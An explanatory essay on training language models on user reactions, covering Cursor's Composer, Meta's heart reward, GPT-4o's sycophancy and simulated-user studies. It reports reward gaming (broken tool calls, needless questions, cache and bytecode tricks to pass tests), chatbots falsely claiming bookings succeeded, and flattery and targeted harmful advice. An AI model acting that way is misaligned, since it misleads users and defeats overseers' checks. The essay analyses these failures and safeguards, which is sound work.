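Suppose users complain only about failures. Model A fails 30 percent of its tasks, and users complain about 80 percent of those failures. Model B fails 40 percent of its tasks, but it sounds so confident that users complain about only 40 percent of its failures.

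| Per 100 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 70 | 60 |
| Failed, and the user complained | 24 | 16 |
| Failed, and the user didn't complain | 6 | 24 |
| Average reward, at −1 per complaint | −0.24 | −0.16 |

B gets the higher reward, although it fails a third more often. It would keep getting the higher reward until it failed 60 percent of its tasks, because 40 percent of 60 is also 24.

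The earlier correction for a detector's errors would recover both failure rates only if the company knew the recall of complaints for each model. Every update produces a new model with unknown recall, and training would tend to lower recall because the updates favor models whose failures draw fewer complaints.

A better detector wouldn't solve the problem either. If B's users believe that their tasks succeeded, they aren't dissatisfied, and even a perfect detector of dissatisfaction would rate B higher until they discovered the failures. Other users may see that B is wrong but not bother to argue. A survey could find those users, but it would still miss the ones who believe that B succeeded.

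Model B is invented, but some evidence suggests that training can have this effect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's ratings led models to mislead the raters on factual and coding questions.

### Cursor's live training

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Cursor keeps the cycle to about five hours so that the reactions come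 from the version it is updating, or one very close to it. Reactions to an older version would make training harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

In a comparison with users of Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margin of error. If the changes are relative and 10 percent of follow-ups were dissatisfied before, 9.7 percent were afterwards. Faster replies could explain some of that drop. The training also probably rewarded these signals or similar ones, in which case the figures show that it worked as designed but are weaker evidence that users were better off. It is encouraging that both follow-ups and edits improved, because a confident tone is less likely to make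 users keep a bad edit than to stop them complaining about it.

Cursor also reports two ways in which Composer gamed the reward.

The first involved broken tool calls. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by issuing a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1, and that Composer has a 20 percent chance of completing a task. Attempts then earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely. Any alternative becomes more likely, including a broken call, even though no broken call has ever earned a reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average for attempting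 the task.

The second involved needless questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some requests do need clarifying, but the reward never made further questions a bad choice, so Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, but hasn't said how. One possible fix is to penalize questions about things the user has already specified.

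These questions could also have reduced the number of dissatisfied follow-ups, because people usually just answer when asked a question. The Tab reward has the same gap, since showing no suggestion earns 0, but there it is harmless because the programmer just keeps typing. Someone who has given an agent a job is waiting for the result.

### Are real users harder to fool?

Cursor accepts that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but argues that it is also easier to catch. Cheating on a benchmark just raises the score, but real users with work to do are "less forgiving", so every attempt at gaming effectively becomes a bug report.

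This argument has some merit. Users eventually lose patience with an agent that keeps asking questions, a reaction that automated tests don't measure. Benchmarks are also easy to game. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks such as restoring a feature removed from a program, using the program's tests as the reward. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface.

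But Cursor's examples don't support the argument very well. Cursor credits monitoring, not complaints, with exposing the needless questions, and it doesn't explain how it found the broken tool calls. The claim that a higher reward means a better model is also conditional on "if our reward truly captures what users want", and whether it does is the point in dispute.

Users and tests are vulnerable to different tricks. A leftover cache can defeat a test but may not fool users, who may be more easily misled by a confident summary of unfinished work, which can't defeat a test. Users' reactions also come too early to catch some failures. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security hole found two months later doesn't affect the reward for the edit that caused it. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because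 users will be judging a finished result. That should help with incomplete work, but not with hidden security holes. Cursor's argument is sound for failures that users notice quickly, and its tests before each release may catch some of the others.

### Provocation and manipulation

Researchers had already found that the choice of signal affects what a chatbot learns to do. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would react to a reply, had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies, and picked the one with the highest predicted score. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for undesirable qualities. The table shows some of the signals. The second column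 is the percentage of comparisons the new replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user will reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user will write at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user will write at least 5 words and sound joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

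Treating a user's departure as a failure produced the highest share of controversial replies and no gain in quality. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen replies may have provoked users into answering. The percentages appear to come from about 200 replies per method, so the differences in unfriendliness could be due to chance, but the halving of controversial replies under the joy signal probably isn't. However, a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

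Picking from 20 candidates limits how far a chatbot's behavior can change. Williams and colleagues instead retrained a model repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They mostly used Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which makes it a simple version of Model B.

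In another setting, users talked about personal problems, and only 2 percent of them would approve of a reply that encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to give the other 98 percent appropriate advice. It received background information hinting that the susceptible users were gullible, but the result didn't depend on that particular hint.

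The remedies they tried worked only partly:

- Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's results on safety benchmarks.
- Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.
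- Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 percent of users.

Language models played the users in these experiments, and some were instructed to reward harmful replies. The study therefore shows what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. Within a year, two large companies had reported milder problems from similar training on real people's ratings.

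### GPT-4o and the thumbs ratings

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

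A hypothetical example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main reward and 2 points higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings are added to the main reward with a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.6 higher overall. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

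OpenAI described this as an early assessment and listed other changes that may have contributed, including changes to memory. Its explanation is plausible and comes from the people with the best access to the evidence, but OpenAI didn't report testing the thumbs reward by itself, so we don't know how much of the flattery the reward caused. Williams and colleagues had already noted that it was unclear how much flattery in general comes from this kind of training and how much from the text that models first learn from.

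Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, looking at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence that the update was good, because the training had rewarded the same kind of approval. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update because users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for flattery and to block releases over such problems even when the user data look good.

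OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when people come to regret the advice they got, but it won't when they never find out the advice was bad. In the experiments on flattering advice, people were also more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

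### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward based on real users' feedback in a live product and reported the drawbacks in unusual detail. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The helpfulness scores come from a model, not from users.

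| Weight on hearts | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every reply. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Per million replies, the version with the highest weight earned about 280 more hearts and produced about 21,000 more replies containing "bye".

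Goodbyes explain little of the gain, though. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would raise hearts by only about 2 percent, not 28. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone, and the increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The number of hearts doesn't show whether those users got better support or just more agreeable company. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals low scores.

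Hearts did have some validity. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts that ten earlier versions of the chatbot received. However, none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, and a signal that ranks such models well can still become misleading once it is the training target.

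### Evidence that training on reactions can help

All these systems reward the user's reaction itself. Another approach uses what the user wrote to produce a better answer, then trains the model to prefer that answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, did this with conversations from WildChat. A language model classified 26.5 percent of users' messages as renewed attempts with feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?" Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the earlier replies using this feedback, and the researchers trained it to prefer the new versions. They also gave the model a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from that user's other conversations.

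Ten people then compared 50 replies each without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6 percent of cases. A second method, which chose among possible replies using only the summaries, won 74.0 percent of its comparisons. These results are fairly strong evidence of improvement, although the judges weren't the users who had written the requests.

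The users' feedback accounts for only part of the improvement. When another language model compared Llama's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, Llama's won 32.5 percent of the time before training, 46.3 percent after training on replies rewritten without the feedback, and 52.0 percent after training on replies rewritten with it. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following, the two kinds of training produced nearly the same results, 34.7 and 35.2 percent. The feedback seems to help most with what particular users want, which standard tests don't measure. That may also help explain the mixed results that Liu, Zhang and Choi got from training on complaints.

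Filtering mattered even more. Jin and colleagues removed rewrites that a separate reward model scored below the original, along with other poor examples. Training on the feedback gained more than 20 points on their tests of real requests with this filtering, but only 2.5 without it. The method therefore relied on the reward model's scores as well as on users' feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) also proposes learning selectively from users.

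This approach has an advantage for Model B. If users don't complain about a failure, there is no feedback to rewrite from, so the model learns nothing from that failure. With a reward of −1 per complaint, the model would avoid a penalty for the same failure, so training would favor failures that users don't complain about over those that they do.

Other recent studies support the same conclusion, with weaker evidence about real users. Wang and colleagues report that their OpenClaw-RL system adapted to individual preferences within about ten sessions, but the users were simulated. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) trained a model that asks a non-expert what they want, and penalized it each time the answer was "don't care". During training, the penalty fell and a separate score for how well the model met the person's intentions rose. A signal and its intended target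 can therefore improve together. It probably helped that "don't care" is a reaction to one specific question, so it has fewer possible causes than a judgment of a whole conversation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, account for missing feedback. A user who doesn't copy a reply hasn't necessarily rejected it, and some replies are more likely than others to get any reaction. Their method estimates and corrects for these differences, and it improved training on several models and datasets. The comparison of Models A and B needs this kind of correction. However, the correction would have to be re-estimated as the model changed, and reactions alone probably couldn't reveal a failure that no user noticed.

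### Safeguards and their limits

A company that trains a model on user reactions can also survey a random sample of users about whether the model's responses met their needs, and keep the survey results out of the reward. If complaints fall while the share of users who say "no" stays level, the training has probably changed how people complain rather than how well the model serves them. The survey loses its value as a check if the company also uses it to choose between versions. A company that produces a new version every five hours makes about 34 a week, and the best-scoring of 34 equally good versions would beat the average by about two standard errors through luck alone. Using the survey sparingly is safer, for instance to compare the current version once a month with an older one that a random group of users has kept.

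Model B could still do well in such a survey. To find the failures its users don't report, someone has to check conversations in which nobody complained. Of these, 6 of A's 76 (8 percent) are failures, compared with 24 of B's 84 (29 percent). If reviewers who could tell whether a task had succeeded checked 50 from each model, they would expect to find about 4 failures for A and 14 for B. Reviewers can check code by running it and bookings by looking up the reservation, but it may be impossible to check advice about a quarrel.

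Combining signals helps if they make different mistakes. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) tested this on about 2,100 conversations that the users had rated. One method had a language model read the transcript. The other used only timing and how similar the messages were in meaning, which shows, for example, whether the chatbot kept repeating itself. Given two conversations by the same user, the first method picked the higher-rated one 70.0 percent of the time, the second 68.2 percent, and the two combined 80.2 percent.

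The two methods disagreed on 38.7 percent of pairs, close to the 43 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. The same calculation implies that both were wrong on roughly 12 percent. Gooding and Grefenstette didn't train a model on the combined score. Training could push a model toward the conversations that both methods misjudge, which might increase the share that both get wrong. Signals can also miss the same problem. Users who believe a confident but wrong answer are likely to keep the code and not complain.

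Companies can also limit how strongly a signal influences training. In the Meta experiment, the lower weight on hearts produced a third of the gain in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness seen with the higher weight, without the repeated goodbyes. The researchers also used a common precaution, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They suggest that future training reward hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high, so that charming but unhelpful replies aren't rewarded. But nobody knew the right weight in advance, and even the lower one nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye". In the experiments with simulated users, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, so even limited training on a signal isn't necessarily safe.

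Harm needs its own measures, and averages can hide it. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful encouragement to 2 percent of users in 80 percent of their conversations, and to nobody else. If all users talk to it equally often, 1.6 percent of conversations are harmful, and a random sample of 100 has a 20 percent chance of containing none. A more sensitive test is to send the chatbot the same request with different information about the user and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues did this with their own model and saw the difference directly. The test works only if testers vary the trait the model has learned to respond to.

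The least risky use of complaints is to find faults for people to examine. According to Heule and Katz, Cursor has an agent search its logs every week for new or growing problems and file tickets for them. In one concentrated effort, the company cut unexpected tool errors by a factor of about ten. Complaints can also be turned into tickets, and a false flag then wastes a little of an engineer's time instead of altering the model. This approach is slower than automatic training and finds only the faults that users notice. It can also go wrong in a similar way if managers judge engineers by the number of complaints, since engineers could lower that number by making the complaint button harder to find. A fairer way to judge a repair is to rerun the original request and check whether the tests survive.
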